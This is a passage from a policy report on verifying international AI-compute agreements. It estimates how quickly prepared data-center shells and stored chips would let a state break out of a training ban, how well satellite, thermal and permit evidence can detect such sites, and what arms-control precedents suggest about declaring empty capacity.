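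*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of sites with about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would match the 100,000-chip cluster while drawing about 5 MW each. If splitting the run cut utilization from 40 to 30 percent, training would take 195 days instead of 146. A party with stored chips and no large shell would still save time by accepting this seven-week delay, since it would otherwise spend at least 4 months fitting out a shell or 15 months building on a site with secured power.

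A split run can also begin before all its sites are ready. Suppose two of the twenty sites come online at the start of each month. If the party waits for the last pair, it starts nine months after the first pair is ready and finishes almost 14 months after that first pair is ready. If it starts with the first pair and adds the others as they open, it finishes in a little over nine months. This assumes that new sites can join without interrupting the run, which would be hard.

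Commercial developers have less reason to split training across sites. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that training on a single site would remain the norm for about two years. It projected that the largest run at the end of that period would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's planned Fairwater site would have room for twice that. Using more sites also adds network links that can fail and permits to obtain. But splitting a run lets a company use spare power wherever it has some.

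A government hiding a violation would weigh these costs differently. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centers if they are legal, but they expect cheaters would probably turn to highly distributed training if an agreement banned them. They therefore recommend monitoring chips first and buildings second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also concludes that evaders could train models at close to frontier scale, even at the low end of its range of run lengths.

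A party that splits a run across sites can use a collection of small rooms, many of them in ordinary data centers, instead of one building with 100 MW. The total power of its prepared space and the network links between sites then matter more than the size of any one site. Splitting a run also makes it easier to avoid limits on the size of a single cluster. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap processing speed at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A site with 5,000 chips would be under either cap if inspectors applied it site by site.

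### During a pause and after a collapse

Members of an agreement may keep adding capacity while they obey it. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months during a pause, and a country that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen frontier. If it starts cheating after a year of pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

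The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it takes to deter it. In Gan's example, the burden of that monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits once the response time falls below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, and they depend on assumed values for what each country would gain or lose.

Gan's model assumes that every new chip has somewhere to run. Computing that doubles every six months quadruples each year, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing per watt in leading clusters grows only 1.34-fold a year. The power available to the computers would therefore have to triple every year. Nobody is building at that pace, so a shortage of data halls would make growth considerably slower than Gan assumes, and a large stock of shells would bring it closer to his rate.

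An agreement might also end openly, with every member free to train again. A country's running capacity would then be limited by its delivered chips or by the halls ready to hold them, whichever was smaller. In the United States, a year's AI chip deliveries at the 2026 rate need about 13 GW of sites, including cooling and losses, while developers complete about 11 GW of data centers a year. The next table shows how much new AI capacity would be running with and without 10 GW of powered shells in US owners' hands on the day the agreement collapsed. It assumes that all new sites are available for AI.

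| Situation at the collapse | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and chip production never stopped | 13 GW with the shells, 11 without | 26 with, 22 without | 39 with, 33 without |
| Construction had stopped, chip production had not | 10 with, 0 without | 15.5 with, 5.5 without | 26.5 with, 16.5 without |
| Both had stopped | 0 either way | 0 either way | 13 either way |

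The calculation assumes that restarted construction delivers its first halls after 18 months and that chip factories take two years to resume production. If neither industry had stopped, the shells only close the gap of 2 GW a year between chip deliveries and construction. If construction had stopped but chip factories had kept working, perhaps to supply permitted uses, the whole stock is useful throughout the three years and gives its owner a lead equal to about 11 months of building. If both had stopped, the shells add nothing, because developers can build new ones before the chips arrive.

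After three years in the middle situation, the United States would have 60 percent more new capacity with the shells than without them. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace, so 60 percent more computing would make AI research about 27 percent faster.

The first few gigawatts of prepared sites would matter more than the rest. At the planned density of OpenAI's Abilene site, the 2.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for the largest training run of late 2027 would need only about 1.5 GW. A country with that much ready could attempt a run of that size, and additional shells would let it run more experiments and serve more users. A mid-sized country could therefore compete in frontier training with a modest stock of buildings if it could get the chips.

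Most new gigawatt sites would come too late to affect the first two years of a race. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimates that Abilene takes about two years from groundbreaking to reach 1.2 GW, and that Meta's Hyperion takes four to five years to reach more than 1.5 GW. The early race would therefore rely mainly on buildings that were standing or well under way when the agreement ended. If computing power per watt kept improving by 1.34 times a year during the agreement, a shell completed three years before it ended could hold 2.4 times as much computing power as when it was new, on the same power supply.

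### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from a party that has a powered shell and 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage, and whose breakout takes 9 to 15 months. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Breakout time, months |
|---|---|
| None | 9–15 |
| Chips already running in a declared hall | 5 |
| Chips take two years to get | 30–31 |
| 10,000 chips in place of 100,000 | 52–58 |
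| Run of 10^27 FLOP | 14–20 |
| 30% utilization | 10–16 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization | 6–12 |
| One more year of algorithmic progress | 6–12 |
| 200,000 chips, with twice the crews | 6–12 |

The location and number of the chips affect the result most, and outsiders know little about either. The technical assumptions change the breakout time by a few months in either direction, but they apply equally to every starting point, so they don't change how many months a prepared site saves.

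The time saved depends on how long a fit-out takes, and there is little evidence on that. A government could fit out a shell in less than the assumed 4 to 10 months if it had stored cooling units and switchgear beside it. It could need longer if sanctions kept suppliers away. The time saved relative to bare land also depends on whether the party can generate its own power.

The formula also leaves out failed runs. A country that had obeyed a pause for several years might have lost experienced engineers, and its first attempt at a large run could fail, as DeepSeek's did on Huawei chips. A second attempt at the 5×10^26 run would add as much as five months in any hall.

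## Can outsiders find and measure a site before the chips arrive?

The other members of an agreement can judge a party's breakout time only as well as they know its sites. They can usually find a large site once crews start clearing land, and they can estimate its capacity once the cooling equipment is installed outside the building. Before then, they may see a big new building beside a substation without knowing whether it is a data center. Facilities below about 10 MW are hard to find even when they are running. In the United States, outsiders also rely on published permits, which other countries may not provide.

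### What outsiders can see at each stage

Epoch AI learns of AI data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other firms' databases, then buys satellite images and looks for permits. For example, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch found a large patch of freshly cleared land in images of Madison County. It confirmed the site by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. Comparing buildings works well for companies that repeat a design, but would work less well for a ministry building its first data center.

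| Stage | What outsiders can see | What they can infer about capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Land held | Nothing on the ground, perhaps a news report or tax agreement | Very little |
| Permits and grid power secured | Air-quality, water and building permits, where governments publish them | Planned generators and buildings |
| Powered shell | Cleared land, roofs, a substation, sometimes generators | A rough figure from floor area and the substation |
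| Fitted-out hall without chips | Chillers or cooling towers, but no heat | IT power, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Running cluster | Turning fans, water vapour, heat, parked cars | The same, plus evidence that the hall is in use |

Banked land is the hardest to track, because a purchase changes nothing on the ground. Epoch lists a data center only after construction starts, so its database leaves out sites at the first two stages. Outsiders can sometimes find early documents, such as the tax agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight project. MISO, a regional grid operator, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for data centers. But utility filings are often private, and hardly any Texas developers have let ERCOT publish their survey answers.

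Permits are the best evidence of what a developer plans. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Developers often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their combined power is a guide to the site's peak power. This guide is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their peak load. A permit application for gas turbines can also include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner.

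Once work begins, free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A US substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, and only the cables coming out of it are visible.

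### Estimating capacity from the cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat is a guide to the power. Epoch identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into a capacity for each unit. Epoch then calculates:

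IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch multiplies IT power by a further ratio to get total facility power. The default ratio is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

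Few sites can be checked this cleanly. Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors were smaller where Epoch had another reference value, with estimates between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch's further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

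If Epoch puts a hall at 100 MW and could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true capacity is between 71 and 140 MW. If the hall were full at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 5×10^26 FLOP run would take between 104 and 204 days, with a central estimate of 146. This uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty over whether a party has spare chips at all.

Estimates for an empty hall have another source of error, because the computing it could hold depends on which chips go in. For a running site, Epoch infers the chips from the owner's purchases and the date the site opened. An empty hall has no opening date, so Epoch has to guess. On Epoch's latest figures, Huawei's chips at Horinger use about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as the chips at Colossus 2, so a hall with enough power for 100,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 2's chips could run only about 40,000 H100-equivalents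 of Huawei's.

Epoch reduces these errors by comparing sources. Its six estimates for each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power, and it settled on 147 MW. At Horinger, the cooling came to 286 MW, the substation to 304 MW and the backup generators to 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. All three can be on site before any chips arrive.

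The method can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less viable as racks draw more power.

Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) reports that the database held 13 US sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at its launch in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026. By November the estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent, and Epoch AI has since extended the database to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT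 power. These percentages count only chips already in use. A country could build 10 GW of empty halls without changing them, so they don't measure what share of the world's latent capacity outsiders have found.

### Why an empty shell is harder to identify

Epoch distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A powered shell as Netzer defines it has no cooling or generators, so it can only be identified by its substation, which a factory may also have. A shell that fits Miller Thomson's description also has generators, so it is easier to recognise.

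Crews began clearing all three zones of the Horinger campus at the same time. Epoch AI treats the West and South zones as AI sites because they later gained enough cooling, and excludes the North Zone because it did not. That is probably right for a campus whose purpose is known. But a shell still waiting for its chillers would look the same as the North Zone, so an observer could wrongly rule it out.

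Statistical methods have a similar weakness. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) screens data centers for AI use by power capacity, rack density, type of cooling, liquid cooling, energy overhead and size. An unfilled shell has no racks and little or no cooling, so most of those measures are blank. The model is meant to flag likely AI sites, not to classify them definitively, partly because operators disclose so little.

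Floor area can serve as a fallback for estimating a site's power capacity when no power figure is available. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) confirms that a data center's power capacity correlates strongly with its square footage, and uses floor area and climate, among other features, to fill in missing power figures. Its sample consists of hyperscale sites, whose use is already known. AI racks also draw far more power than ordinary ones, so two buildings of the same size can differ widely in power use. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW in 2,000 square metres, a 120,000-square-metre hall could hold 600 MW of computers. Older, sparser racks in the same space might use a small fraction of that.

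A shell also draws almost no power, so it gives off little heat, and a thermal image can't distinguish it from an empty warehouse. Thermal images can show whether a hall is running. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image that it says shows activity inside a data center in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mining company owns that data center, so heat alone does not identify an AI site either.

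Thermal images are more useful once the cooling is installed, because cooling without heat indicates a fitted-out hall that nobody is using. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland data-center campus with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone images from 9 March 2026 showed its rooftop cooling fully installed, but SynMax's thermal review found that it was not operating. Thermal images can't show whether the building lacked chips, power or a customer. SynMax also sells this kind of monitoring.

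Outsiders who fail to identify a shell can still get some warning, because fitting it out takes about 4 to 10 months and the chillers have to arrive in that time. A fitted-out hall is much easier to measure but takes only a month or two to fill with chips. Either way, outsiders need regular images. Epoch's timeline for Horinger has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, and Building 4 had received its missing cooling towers by the second date. A crew could fit out a whole shell in a gap that long. A monitoring body with a larger budget could order images every few weeks.

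### Where detection fails as facilities get smaller

The best public test of satellite detection used a data-center classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of facilities or the number of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly flagged.

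In their own July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten explain why detection should fail at about this size by comparing a facility's cooling and power use with those of ordinary buildings.

| Size in H100-equivalents | IT power | Cooling visible outside | Where else similar cooling appears | Other users with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
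| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar packaged units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A 10 MW facility stands out because it needs industrial cooling on a building of only 2,000 square metres, while the chillers at a 1 MW facility could belong to a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They also find that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

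The paper cautions that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest facility that anyone could find. More effort might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The paper does not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, which could stop inspectors before the technical limits do.

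Their comparison assumes that the cooling is installed and the chips are drawing power. An empty 10 MW shell has neither sign, so outsiders would see only a small building. No published test appears to measure how large an empty site must be before outsiders notice it. Within days, a running 10 MW hall could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Outsiders would therefore have to find halls that are barely detectable when running and probably undetectable when empty.

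### Open and closed countries

Even in the United States, public records are incomplete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local disclosure laws vary. Some permits never appear online, and without them Epoch can't predict a site's development far ahead, especially before construction starts. Outsiders often don't know which AI company uses a finished site, because rental agreements are secret.

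In China, outsiders depend more on images and on what companies and officials choose to announce. For Horinger, Epoch used seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. It judged that Building 4 was not yet fully operating in March 2026, partly because no vapour was rising from its new cooling towers. By May, blurred colours on the fans indicated that they were turning, and cars were parked out front. A local government notice that Building 2's completion filing had gone through in September helped Epoch project a December opening for that building.

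Horinger was a fairly easy case because Huawei itself had announced the campus. Another Chinese site, the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, has a similar mix of sources. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera investigation that used satellite images to follow the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a first phase in service about 15 months later. The images can show when the buildings went up, but the capacity figures came from the developer, Envision, which says the campus could eventually hold up to a million AI chips and draw more than 2 GW. The first phase, delivered in late October 2026, has about 200 MW.

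Local opposition is also a weaker source of information in China. In the United States and Europe, disputes over electricity prices, water and noise bring data-center plans into the news early. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, an AFP report from August 2026, notes that China tightly controls dissent. A data center's appearance can also mislead observers. AFP describes Huawei's largest, in Guizhou province, as a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower.

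Outsiders learn about a site later in a closed country. They might first notice a US project from its permit application and a Chinese one from its cleared land. They can then measure the cooling equally well in either country, but the US site is more likely to have a permit to check the estimate against.

### What inspectors would add

Utility records would be most useful at the stages where images reveal little. An empty shell draws almost no power, but its connection agreement states how many megawatts the utility has promised and by when. An inspector could use those agreements to tell a warehouse with a 2 MW supply from a shell with 100 MW, and to find reserved sites where no work has begun. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation but complements images because the two methods work independently.

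With building plans, outsiders would have to estimate much less. The plans show the floor's load limit, the routes for cooling pipes and the size of the electrical rooms. An engineer could use these to tell whether a shell suits dense AI racks or would need rework. Inspectors could then visit to check that the building matches its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

Supplier records could give the earliest warning. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest that documents from data-center suppliers could help reveal undeclared sites, since these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. Buyers of large transformers wait more than two years for delivery, so an order could appear in a manufacturer's books before anyone clears the land. Baker and colleagues also propose inspecting suspect sites, using satellite images and public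 reports to help choose them.

Inspectors would still need a list of places to look. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW and 400 between 10 and 100 MW, although the second figure could be anywhere from 225 to 1,100. Inspectors could realistically visit all of those, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim also expect their estimates to miss many sites in China and many smaller company-owned ones. These counts cover working data centers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of empty shells, so inspectors would probably have to compile one from utilities' connection agreements.

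## How have arms control agreements treated empty or unfinished capacity?

For about a century, governments have dealt with unfinished and empty weapons capacity by scrapping it, freezing it, counting it or requiring early notice of it. Most of these assets belonged to states and had a single use, whereas a data-center shell usually belongs to a company and could hold ordinary servers as easily as AI chips. The closest match for a shell is therefore the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notice rule for civilian plants. The rules on empty missile silos suit a fitted-out data hall better than a shell.

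### Unfinished silos under SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) that covered offensive missiles. It barred both countries from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Most of these launchers were silos (reinforced shafts that hold one missile each). An agreed statement let each side finish the launchers it was already building. The ceiling on submarine launchers also included those under construction. Each side could add a limited number of submarine launchers if it retired older launchers.

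The agreement set no number for silos and did not require the parties to declare them. Each side counted the other's silos, mainly by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide their work. The US count was 1,618 Soviet launchers, including about 90 silos under construction, according to a Defense Department paper attached to Connor's White House memo *SALT Compliance* (1976). An unfinished silo therefore had the same status as a finished one, but starting a new silo that autumn would have been a violation.

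In early 1973 Soviet crews began digging more silos. Moscow said these would be launch-control centers, and US analysts eventually agreed that they probably were. But the analysts could not find any design feature that would prevent their later conversion to launchers, and the Soviets would not agree to add a visible one. If construction had continued in the same pattern across the whole missile force, the Soviet Union would have gained about 150 potential launchers, a 9 percent increase over the original count.

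The US government closed the matter in early 1977 on the basis that the silos were in use as control centers, according to a State Department report quoted in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank. The paper objected that the silos reportedly had blow-away doors and suspension equipment like a launcher's, so the Soviet Union might be able to convert them with little warning. The US government settled the dispute, which lasted about four years, by judging the silos on their current use rather than on what they could become. That approach would not work for an empty shell, which has no current use.

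The two governments also had to define when an old launcher counted as dismantled. In 1974 they agreed that reactivating a dismantled launcher must not take substantially less time than building a new one. A powered shell would fail this test, because it takes 4 to 10 months to bring into use, while building on bare land with on-site power takes 18 to 36 months. To pass, its owner would have to remove the electrical supply as well as the computers, and perhaps give up the grid reservation.

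The 1974 rule led to a dispute over private property. In 1975 the Soviet side complained that the United States could too quickly reactivate 177 launchers for its obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles. Private owners or state and local governments held more than 85 percent of the launchers. The United States replied that it had retired all of them years before the agreement, so the rule did not apply, and that salvage crews had welded the lids shut on nearly all of them.

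SALT I limited missile silos but not the missiles inside them. The two delegations agreed during the negotiations that a silo's dimensions could increase by no more than 10 to 15 percent, yet the Soviet SS-19 had about 50 percent more volume than the SS-11 it replaced and still complied. A limit on data-center buildings or megawatts would have a similar weakness, because the same hall can hold more computing power as chips improve.

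The Defense Department paper found no clear-cut Soviet violation that harmed the United States, although the administration wrote it to answer critics in Congress. The Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers and admitted the delay before Washington raised it. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in 1979, kept the ban on starting construction of new fixed launchers.

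### Empty launchers under New START

New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic arms, set three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and counted for deployed bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

An empty silo counted toward New START's limit of 800 the same as a full one. This was meant to make it harder to "break out" of the treaty by keeping spare launchers, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. A party with 700 deployed systems could keep at most 100 others in reserve.

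The 1991 START treaty treated nearly every launcher as if it held a missile. As a result, the United States had to count empty silos from its retired Peacekeeper missile as deployed, along with 96 submarine tubes that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. New START set one limit on launchers that contained missiles and another on all launchers, which required the parties to notify each other whenever a missile went into a launcher or came out.

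A new silo counted toward the total only once its builders first installed and closed the door, and a submarine's launch tubes counted only once the submarine was launched. Both events are easier to date than the moment a launcher becomes usable. For a data center, the closest visible equivalent may be the arrival of cooling equipment outside the building.

Under New START, the parties supplemented satellite monitoring by sharing a database of their forces, giving every missile a unique identifier, and inspecting each other's bases. Inspectors could also visit formerly declared sites to confirm that the sites were not being used for prohibited purposes.

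The United States used the 800 limit to keep a reserve. It retained all 454 of its ICBM silos but loaded only 400 and kept the others "warm", meaning ready for reactivation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START*. It stored the 50 missiles it had removed, and the treaty did not limit the number of missiles in storage. Reloading them would have increased the deployed ICBM force by an eighth.

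Hans Kristensen, in *Obama Administration Decision Weakens New START Implementation*, criticised the decision because the Air Force was destroying 100 other empty silos at the same time. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* defends the treaty's approach, arguing that stored missiles matter less when the number of spare launchers is limited and that the parties had also banned systems designed for "rapid reload".

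Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. At the time, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described reports of a handshake deal for six months of restraint.

Moscow and Washington now have neither a formal arms control treaty nor tacit understandings, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the old limits for a time, but Washington wants any new agreement to include China. On 19 October 2026, Donald Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in November, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. By then, no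 new limits had replaced those in New START.

### Early notice under IAEA safeguards

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that no material goes into weapons. Its safeguards do not cap the number of plants, but each state has to report new ones and supply design information, which inspectors use to plan their monitoring.

The original rule, Code 3.1, dates from 1976. States normally had to report a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, according to Carnegie Endowment (2009). This left the IAEA too little time to plan, so it changed the rule in the early 1990s. Under modified Code 3.1, a state has to submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction. South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* adds that verification becomes harder once reactors or centrifuges are almost finished.

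The change led to a legal dispute with Iran. Code 3.1 is part of the technical arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement. The IAEA and a state can amend these arrangements by exchanging letters, without a vote in the national legislature. Iran accepted the modified version this way in February 2003. In March 2007 it wrote that it intended to return to the older rule, according to a legal statement by the IAEA (2009). The IAEA holds that neither side can change an agreed arrangement alone, while Iran disputes that the modified rule binds it. The safeguards agreement itself requires information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", which does not settle which version applies.

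The dispute was still open in February 2024, when the IAEA reported that Iran had broken ground on a reactor without giving the notice the modified rule requires. This account comes from FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), a brief from a US advocacy group critical of Iran.

For data centers, the older rule would require notice six months before chips arrive. Some shells take less time than that to fit out, so other members might learn of a site before the interior work began or halfway through it. If developers had to give notice when they decided to build, members would have 17 to 34 months before chips arrived at a site with its own power, and longer if the site was waiting for a grid connection. Neither rule would cover a land bank, because its owner has not yet decided to build.

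A reactor's purpose is also clear when its owner decides to build it, but a speculative developer may start a data-center shell without knowing whether the tenant will use it for AI. A rule requiring notice when a developer decides to build would therefore have to cover every large data center, including many that never hold an AI chip.

### Chemical weapons plants and their buildings

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to build chemical weapons production plants. They must close any plants they already have, then destroy them or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use.

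The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each member first to declare what it has, including every plant's precise location, down to the building number, and the names of all its owners and operating companies since 1946. The definition of a plant covers standard buildings as well as specialised ones, so a member cannot remove the equipment, keep a standard building and call the plant destroyed.

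The count falls as members destroy capacity. Members submit yearly plans and reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends its own inspectors. According to the text published by the OPCW, the plans list the capacity, buildings and equipment that a member will destroy and the methods it will use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most complete success among the precedents. Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to a United Nations report. The OPCW still inspects former sites. Seven of the converted plants remain under its monitoring, according to an undated page from India's national authority, NACWC.

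Article V of the convention also requires a converted plant to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant in the same country. This standard works for chemical plants because an ordinary fertiliser or drug factory would need substantial changes before it could make nerve gas. With data centers, any conversion to ordinary use would pass, because a shell leased to a cloud company is as easy to fill with AI chips as the empty shell next to it.

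The Chemical Weapons Convention could ban production capacity outright because its members wanted no chemical weapons at all. A compute agreement would permit some training and a great deal of other computing, so its members would still need data halls.

### Warships on the slipway

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five powers' fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It named the ships each power could keep, and Article II required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all others, "built or building" (official British text, FCDO 1924).

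In 1921 the United States offered to scrap 15 of its own unfinished warships, two of them already launched, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The final treaty let it complete two of the 15 in exchange for retiring two older battleships. The treaty's scrapping table lists the other 13 with an age of zero, according to a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand.

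Two of those 13 ships were completed as aircraft carriers. The treaty let the powers convert some unfinished hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal limit of 27,000. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a specialist blog. All four became major fleet carriers. The limit on battleships held, but part of the investment moved into a type of ship that proved more important in the next war. A developer could also convert a cancelled AI campus to a use that an agreement regulates less strictly, such as general cloud computing. Unlike a carrier, the campus could be converted back within months.

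The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Its parties told each other when they laid down and completed replacement ships, and foreign observers could usually watch the shipyards, where a battleship took years to build. In 1930 the London naval treaty (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the pause by barring its parties from starting replacement capital ships until the end of 1936. Japan then gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

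The treaty also covered merchant ships that a navy might use in war. Article XIV barred the powers from preparing these ships in peacetime to carry guns, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The treaty did not count or cap the ships themselves, which would have been impractical.

### How close is a data-center shell?

The table compares the assets in these treaties with an empty shell and a fitted-out hall. The data-center times are for an owner who already has chips.

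| Asset | Uses | Usual owner | What is missing | Time to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty missile silo | One | State | Missile | Hours for some Soviet types |
| Nuclear plant before first fuel | Civilian, with possible military use | State or company | Nuclear material | Depends on supply; the older rule gave 180 days' notice |
| Closed chemical weapons plant | Weapons, though some buildings suit ordinary chemistry | State | Equipment and chemicals | No general figure |
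| Capital ship under construction | One, though a few hulls became carriers | State | Armour, guns, machinery | Years |
| Powered shell | Many | Company | Cooling, electrical equipment, chips | 4–10 months |
| Fitted-out hall without chips | Any computing that suits its racks | Company | Chips | 1–2 months |

The figure for silos comes from a 1978 House of Representatives panel quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*. It applies to missiles that gas pushes out of the silo before the engine fires, leaving the silo reusable. If an empty launcher counts because it can be loaded quickly, the data-center equivalent is a fitted-out hall. A powered shell is closer to a silo without its door, which New START did not count.

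New START could also leave stored missiles uncounted because a missile is of little use without a launcher, and launchers are hard to improvise. Stored chips are easier to house. xAI, for example, turned an appliance factory into a working cluster in about four months. A limit on empty halls would therefore do less to keep stockpiled chips out of use than the launcher limit did for stored missiles. It would be most effective against a party that has no suitable industrial buildings or spare power.

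The merchant-ship rule is the best precedent for privately owned, general-purpose assets, but it depended on a visible difference between a cargo ship and one prepared for guns. A data hall prepared for a prohibited training run has no comparable distinguishing feature, because its liquid cooling and dense power distribution would also serve permitted training and running finished models for customers.

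Private ownership is probably the easiest of these differences to handle. Under safeguards, the state answers to the IAEA and gets its information from the plant's operator, and chemical weapons declarations already name private companies. The number of sites looks manageable too. The United States tracked about 1,600 Soviet silos by satellite, and the OPCW dealt with 97 plants. Pilz and Heim's earlier estimate of about 540 working data centers above 10 MW falls between those figures, although nobody has counted the empty ones.

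## Should a compute agreement require prepared sites to be declared?

An agreement should probably require owners to declare large powered shells and fitted-out halls, but not land banks or queue requests. The duties in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues apply to chips, so the owner of an empty hall has nothing to report until chips are on their way. Requiring owners to declare empty sites above about 10 MW would lengthen the notice for most new buildings from two weeks to a year or more. This requirement would be much less useful if inspectors could already account for every AI chip.

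### Existing proposals and empty sites

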